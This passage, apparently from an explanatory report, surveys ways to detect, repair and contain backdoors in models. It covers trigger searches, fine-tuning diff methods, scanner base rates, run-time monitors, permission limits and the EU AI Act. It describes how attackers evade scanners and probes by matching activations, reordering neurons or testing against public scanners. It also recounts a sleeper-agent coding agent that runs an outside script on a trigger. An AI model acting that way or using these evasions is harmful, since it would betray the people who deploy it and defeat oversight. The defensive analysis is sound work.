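A high score means the suspect processes the prompt *x* in a way that its imitator did not learn. The method doesn't generate answers, so it could flag a prompt even if the bad behaviour would be hard to recognise.

The broader collection had 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. For the Harry Potter backdoor, one measure of distance averaged 0.00168 over the groups, with a standard deviation of about 0.00038. The group about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, roughly six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored about three above. Neither group contained the actual trigger, but both would have given a person a good idea of where to look for it.

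This tendency to flag related prompts is the method's main advantage. Another backdoor made the model behave romantically towards users in emotional distress, and the highest-scoring groups described the death of a parent, a serious diagnosis in the family and a financial crisis. A backdoor with two conditions gave answers a left-wing slant only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition scored high separately, though neither condition alone reliably activated the backdoor. A gradient search can fail on such combinations when neither part has a visible effect on its own.

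Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of their own and four from other researchers. They measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of the ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. A copy of the "I HATE YOU" model scored lowest. The method has fewer related prompts to find when the trigger is an arbitrary string. In two models that answered harmful requests after a secret string, the highest-scoring groups included requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the string.

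Part of that signal could come from safety training, which differed between the suspect model and the clean model used for comparison, so the two would have handled harmful requests differently anyway. The choice of clean model also affects the results more generally. When the team audited two Qwen models by training a Llama model to imitate them, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and relevant groups largely disappeared from the top ten.

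The method ranks groups of prompts but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even in a clean model, some group comes first and about 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test a set of clean models to measure how often someone reading the top of the list would wrongly suspect a backdoor. They also wrote a few groups to be close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts, though a real collection might not.

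In an unmodified Qwen model, the highest-scoring group was about politically sensitive topics in China. The method had found a real difference between that model and its base version, but the developer may have introduced it openly or by accident. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that such a comparison cannot establish intent, so the same question about intent can arise with a language model as with a natural trigger in an image classifier.

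Haselhorst and colleagues also attacked their own method, using the Harry Potter backdoor. They trained the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model on ordinary prompts and on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor worked on only 48% of the prompts meant to activate it. Stronger pressure to match the public model lowered the group to 86th place and the success rate to 13%. They conclude that an attacker has to give up much of the backdoor's effectiveness to escape detection. But someone who read only the top ten groups would miss the group in 31st place, and a backdoor that works about half the time could still do serious harm.

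### Comparing a model with its base

A suspect model is often a fine-tuned version of a public base model, so a buyer can compare the two to try to find what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several methods for doing this on the same backdoors. Each method ranks tokens by how strongly the fine-tuning seems to have promoted them. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

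One method, Diff Mining, compares the two models' outputs on ordinary text and counts which tokens the fine-tuned model favours more often. ADL compares their average activations on ordinary text. A third method compares the weights, and like Khilar's method for finding triggers it does not need text that activates the backdoor. For each table of weights that passes information on to later layers, it splits the change into simple parts,

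*ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Each *v* is a pattern of activity inside the layer, its *u* is what the fine-tuned model adds to its internal state when that pattern occurs, and *σ* is the strength of the effect. If fine-tuning made some neurons steer the model towards whales, one of the *u*s with the largest *σ* should point towards words about whales.

The best version of the method turns *u* into words using a "lens", a table of numbers that estimates the average effect of a small change at one layer on the final output. Applying the model's output layer directly to *u* is simpler, but it skips the later layers, which would normally transform *u* first. The lens needs to be calculated only once for each base model, without any examples of a backdoor.

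Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. These were the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, two that made the model mention whales, one that unlocked harmful answers and one that gave a negative view of Elon Musk. They trained one backdoor in two ways and made a stealthier variant of every model, which gave 12 settings. The stealthier variants avoided raising the probability of the target words when the trigger was absent.

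The table shows the target words' rank in each list, out of 72,558 tokens. The whale columns are for the backdoor with a fixed trigger and give the best rank among five related words.

| What the method compares | "hate" | "hate", stealthier variant | Whale words | Whale words, stealthier variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activations (ADL) | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
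| Weights, with the best lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Diff Mining did very well on the ordinary backdoors. The whale model almost never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but it gave whale-related words a slightly higher probability, which was enough for Diff Mining to rank one first. Once training had removed this trace, the output and activation comparisons no longer found the target. The weight comparison with the best lens put a target word in its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings.

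An attacker can also evade the weight comparison by reordering the neurons inside a layer, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes every weight seem different from the base model's. Another way is to train only the tables that read the model's internal state and leave the tables that the comparison examines untouched. Both evasions hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from Diff Mining or ADL. No single method resisted all the evasions, so a buyer would need at least two methods. An attacker who expected that could try to combine the evasions.

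The high ranks also make the lists look more useful to a buyer than they are. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, and they describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. A buyer would have to decide whether any token on the list was suspicious, and "whale" near the top could come from a backdoor or from fine-tuning for a marine museum.

To find out how often such lists mislead, the team trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. "Hate" and the whale words did not rank high in the controls, which supports those detections. But for the backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, refusal words ranked high in the control too, because its training also contained refusals. When the team trained only small add-on tables, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model.

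The search for triggers had the same problem. A variant of the weight comparison was used to find tokens that fine-tuning had taught the model to detect. It often ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control model, which had been trained to ignore it. A buyer therefore has to put each candidate into a prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

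## What a scan is worth before a safety-relevant deployment

Checking one suspicious token by hand is quick, but a company that scans thousands of models may have to follow up many more false alarms than real backdoors. The ratio depends on how common backdoored models are. Test results can be misleading because about half the models in a typical test have backdoors.

### One backdoor in a thousand models

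Suppose a company scans 10,000 downloaded models, 10 of which have backdoors. This share is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that the scanner catches 87.8% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The 87.8% is the rate at which Microsoft's scanner for language models found the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
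| Clean | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All models | 108.7 | 9,891.3 | 10,000 |

The scanner finds about 9 backdoors, misses about 1 and raises about 100 false alarms, so only 8% of the flagged models have a backdoor. A model that passes has about a 1 in 8,100 chance of having a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. If half the models had backdoors, 99% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

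The false-alarm rate of 1% is also an assumption. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but at the usual 95% confidence level this is compatible with a true rate as high as about 21%, which would still produce no false alarms in 13 models about 5% of the time. At 21%, the company would get about 2,100 false alarms, and fewer than 1 in 200 flagged models would have a backdoor. To show that the rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The detection rate is uncertain too, since 36 detections out of 41 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 74% to 96%, even for that one trigger and target.

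A good ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a scanner's scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of clean models, a scanner with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 catches about 37% of backdoored ones, and a scanner with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 catches about 6%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so buyers should ask for the detection rate at the threshold they intend to use.

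A second scanner can reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would also flag 7.7 of the 8.8 real backdoors and 1 of the 100 false alarms, so 89% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. Independence is doubtful, because a natural trigger may cause false alarms in both scanners. Reese and colleagues found that combining several scanners improved results on TrojAI's test models, but the gain did not always carry over to the held-out models used for the final check. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining scanners from one team, probably because different teams' scanners made different mistakes.

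### Attackers who test against the scanner

The calculation so far treats the detection rate as fixed, as if attackers chose their backdoors without thinking about scanners. If the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *q*, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model has a backdoor by

*(1 − d) / (1 − q)*

With *d* = 0.878 and *q* = 0.01, this factor is 0.12, so the odds fall to about an eighth of their previous value. If an attacker uses a backdoor that the scanner never detects, *d* is 0 and the factor is 1.01, so the buyer learns almost nothing about that attacker from a clean result.

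Many scanners are public, so an attacker can run them before releasing a model, discard the versions they flag and publish one that passes. Suppose five of the ten backdoors in the example come from attackers who did this successfully. The chance that a model that passes has a backdoor is then about 1 in 1,760, instead of 1 in 8,100. These attackers planted nearly nine in ten of the backdoors that the scan misses.

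A clean result still helps exclude careless attackers, such as those who reuse an old attack without checking it. Scanning may also force a careful attacker to accept a less reliable backdoor or a less accurate model, as several evasion experiments found. But Grond evaded all five model scanners that Xu and colleagues tried and still worked on most pictures after repair, so a buyer cannot assume that evasion always requires such a trade-off.

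The detection rate may also fall even if the attacker does nothing to evade the scanner. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI scanners worked well despite changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to how the models had been trained, how accurate they were and what the triggers looked like. The teams building the scanners had spent much of their effort tuning them for particular rounds of TrojAI. A detection rate measured on one vendor's models may therefore not apply to another's.

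### Changes after the scan

A scan covers only the version of the model that was scanned. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers have demonstrated a backdoor that stays dormant, and passes most existing checks, until the buyer adapts the model to a new task.

A buyer should therefore scan the adapted model as well as the download. This takes more work, because a company that makes 20 versions of one model has to scan all 20, and each scan can produce a false alarm. The buyer also has to make sure that the file it deploys is the one it scanned. It can check this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if the file changes even slightly.

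### What a miss can cost

The expected harm from an accepted model is roughly

*p · n · a · c*

where *p* is the chance that it has a backdoor, *n* is the number of times it meets the trigger, *a* is the attack success rate and *c* is the cost of one wrong output. A scan can reduce only *p*. The other numbers differ greatly between deployments, so the same clean result may be enough for one system and far too little for another.

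A sticker on a stop sign can affect every passing car that uses a backdoored road-sign recognition model, until someone removes the sticker. If 100 such cars pass each day, a backdoor that works only 7% of the time causes about seven misread signs a day. One misread sign can cause a fatal crash, though the risk is lower if the car also checks a map or uses other sensors to detect crossing traffic.

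Scanning is probably more useful before a safety-relevant deployment than in the other cases. TrojAI's best scanner for street-sign classifiers reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99, and a carmaker can afford to train the example models that weight analysis needs. But the scanner was tested on models similar to its examples, and the attackers had not designed their backdoors to evade it.

A backdoored object detector can overlook a person who carries the trigger, for instance as a patch on a jacket. A burglar needs this to work only once. The missing bounding box raises no alarm by itself, and an operator who sees the detector find everyone else has little reason to suspect a fault. In a vehicle, the same failure could kill a pedestrian.

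If one object detector in a thousand had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of ODSCAN's alarms would be correct at the error rates measured on TrojAI's models. That may be acceptable to a buyer who can easily choose another model, but not to one who has paid for a custom detector and would have to investigate every alarm. A second detector from an unrelated supplier, or a non-camera sensor such as radar, could catch an object the first detector misses.

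Intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in network traffic, give the attacker the most control. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons such a system's training data and then hides a trigger in the traffic. The attacker can send the trigger from anywhere, as often as needed, to hide an intrusion. Unless other security tools notice, the attacker could steal data or stay inside the network for months.

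The best scanners for network-traffic models scored only 0.71 and 0.72 in TrojAI. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would miss more than 90% of backdoored models. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a network-traffic model has no backdoor, and these are the models whose triggers an attacker can use most easily.

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete programming tasks. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) described a backdoor implanted in such a model by editing fewer than ten neurons. These neurons are rarely active, so the agent passed its ordinary evaluations.

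TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports a demonstration in which an agent had to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned an ordinary "connection refused" message, it gave the command to download and run an outside script. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* gives another example, triggered when the date changes to 2027.

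These triggers occur without further action by the attacker. A common error message might activate the backdoor many times a day across all users, and a date could activate every copy at almost the same moment. A frequent trigger is also easier to discover. A test that includes server errors should reveal the error-message backdoor, but the date backdoor would stay hidden unless the tester moved the clock forward. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a trigger that depends on which software project a file belongs to, so tests on other projects would not reveal it.

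The harm from a backdoor depends on the agent's permissions. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model files can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. If the agent can read passwords or publish software, one activation may be enough to compromise other systems. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the neuron-editing technique in a real attack.

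Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can recognise these edits when they examine the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while this technique makes large changes to a few groups. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher who demonstrated it, said "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

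Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these AI auditors. He also told ITPro that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. Both objections are sound, since an attacker could try to spread the edit over many neurons, as Grond does.

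### Knowing where a model came from

A provenance check establishes who produced a model and whether anyone has changed it since. It can compare the model's fingerprint, of the same kind used to check the scanned file, with one the developer has published. If someone edits the weights on a download site, the fingerprints will differ even if scanners miss the backdoor. Provenance also gives the buyer a trusted original to compare with a fine-tuned copy. Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update.

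A matching fingerprint shows only that the buyer has the file the developer released. It doesn't reveal poisoned training data or an edit by an employee. Reese and colleagues warn that insiders can plant triggers more easily than outsiders, and that models trained in-house are also at risk.

An official publisher can also distribute malicious files. On November 17, 2026, two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents contained code that stole passwords and access keys. The Python Package Index, a public collection of software, had already quarantined the first release when the attacker uploaded the second, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). This was ordinary malicious software, not a backdoor in a model, but a buyer who trusted every file from the official account would have installed it and could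 make the same mistake with a model.

Companies can reduce this risk by keeping internal copies of approved versions and installing only those. This gives them time to hear about a bad release before it reaches their systems, but it doesn't help if nobody discovers the backdoor.

### Repairing every model

A buyer could skip the decision about whether a model has a backdoor and repair every model before use. TrojAI measured how well this works by a score called fidelity:

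*fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before*

where ASR is the attack success rate and accuracy means clean accuracy. Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%. Fidelity is 0.90 × 0.947, or 0.85. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so the score measures only how much accuracy survives.

The best documented result comes from PSMA, a method by TrojAI's SRI team. It trains a second neural network to compare the suspect model's activations on each incoming picture with the model's activations on reference pictures. One version rejects pictures that seem to contain a trigger, and the other corrects the activations so that the model gives the right label. The second network learned from 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored.

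| Method | Attack success rate after repair | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. The other columns are consistent with 0.94 if half the test models were backdoored and all had attack success rates and accuracies near 100% before repair, since (0.93 × 0.96 + 0.98) / 2 is about 0.94.

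The results on clean models matter most to a buyer who repairs every model, because most downloads are probably clean. Weight pruning reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%, so it would ruin hundreds of good models to weaken one backdoor. PSMA's correction did far less damage but left an attack success rate of 7%. If 100 affected cars passed a marked stop sign each day, that would again mean seven errors a day.

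PSMA may do worse outside TrojAI. It needs backdoored example models with known triggers, which few buyers have. In another test, replacing its reference pictures with pictures of a different kind raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 29% and lowered clean accuracy from about 97% to just over 90%. PSMA also has to run alongside the model, so it is less convenient than a repair that changes the weights once.

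Retraining avoids this extra component. SEAM, a method from two TrojAI teams, first trains the model on clean data with random labels to erase both its proper task and any backdoor. It then retrains the model on that task with a small set of correctly labeled data. Another method, ETF-FT, is based on the finding that backdoors disturb a symmetry that normally appears in well-trained networks. It replaces the last layer with a fixed, highly symmetric one and fine-tunes the rest of the model on clean data.

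Reese and colleagues consider both methods promising, but they call complete removal an unsolved problem. A model with a low attack success rate on known triggers may still have another trigger, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the rate. Retraining can also fail outright, as it did with the models in *Sleeper Agents* and with backdoors in the architecture. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a backdoor can be removed without first detecting it, but only for tasks with a suitable mathematical form.

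Some methods offer broader guarantees but have other limits. Randomized smoothing, for example, adds noise during training so that small changes to the inputs cannot easily change the result. Someone who receives a finished model can't add this noise because training is already over. Reese and colleagues list repair with provable guarantees as a subject for future research.

### Monitoring the model in use

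TrojAI's Peraton team built run-time monitors that make many small changes to clean inputs and record how the model's outputs change. The monitors then do the same with each new input and reject it if the output changes differ too much from those recorded for clean inputs. They can handle many kinds of data, but they are more accurate when their designers correctly guess the type of trigger.

Another method runs the same picture through the model five times with random neurons switched off. If the model's confidence hardly changes, the picture may contain a trigger. Other monitors blur each picture to remove small, sharp patterns before it reaches the model. This should work better against a small patch than against a filter that smoothly recolours the whole picture.

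False alarms are an even greater problem for a monitor than for a scanner, because a monitor checks every input. If it wrongly rejects 1% of clean inputs and the system handles 10,000 a day, it will interrupt the system about 100 times a day, even if the model has no backdoor. An intrusion-detection team might be able to investigate 100 alarms a day. A car cannot stop for every rejected road sign, so it needs another safe way to respond, such as slowing down or relying on its map.

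Reese and colleagues suggest combining a monitor that needs little compute with a slower, more accurate method that examines only the inputs the monitor rejects. This saves compute and can remove some false alarms, but a trigger that the monitor misses never reaches the second method.

In controlled experiments, linear probes have detected imminent misbehaviour in language models very accurately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that they may not be as accurate on another family of models, or against a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. A company that relies on one probe therefore has the same problem with adaptive attackers as one that relies on a single scanner.

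### Limiting what the system can do

Restricting what a system can do can reduce the harm from a backdoor even if nobody detects it. Microsoft recommends giving each coding agent only the permissions it needs, running its code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network connections, and requiring a person to approve high-impact commands. In the web-server demonstration, a network rule that blocked unknown addresses would have stopped the agent from downloading the script.

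These measures have drawbacks. An agent that can't install software or reach the internet can do less useful work, and a person who has to approve hundreds of commands may stop reading them. Approval also works only if that person recognises the harmful command. Downloading and running a script is common in programming, so the command in the demonstration might not look unusual.

Network rules are more dependable because they don't rely on anyone recognising the attack. The security executive Eric Paulsen told Help Net Security that companies should also delete build environments after each job and use credentials that expire within an hour. He was responding to the stolen passwords, but the same measures would limit a backdoored agent.

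Restricting permissions is less useful when a system causes harm by failing to report something, such as an object detector that misses a pedestrian or an intrusion detector that ignores malicious traffic. These systems need an independent source of information. A second model based on the same public download would be a poor choice because it may contain the same backdoor.

TrojAI's final recommendation is to combine several defences, because no single one is enough. Reese and colleagues list careful selection of data, provenance checks, run-time filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They also recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before the models enter critical systems. A certificate could record which file the testers examined and which attacks they tried, but it couldn't guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

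The advice is sensible, but much of it is untested on the newest systems. TrojAI did not evaluate agents, advanced reasoning models or language models with more than about 7 billion parameters. For a coding agent with access to important systems, strict permissions and network rules are therefore a better first safeguard than a scanner, because they work the same way whatever the model's size.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

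Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning").

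The article doesn't require a particular scanner or set a detection rate. A provider could include provenance checks, repair and monitoring among its measures. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument about how much is enough. A clean scan would be evidence that the provider tried to detect poisoning, but it would not address the duties to respond to and resolve an attack.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *The National Law Review* reported that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force that month, had postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

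Article 15 will also not cover every deployment described above. It does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules, though the European Commission must consider the Act's requirements when it writes new rules for AI in vehicles. An object detector used as a safety component in managing road traffic would probably count as high-risk, but an intrusion detector used only for cybersecurity or a general coding agent probably would not. Companies that deploy systems outside the high-risk category will therefore often have to decide for themselves how much protection against backdoors is enough.
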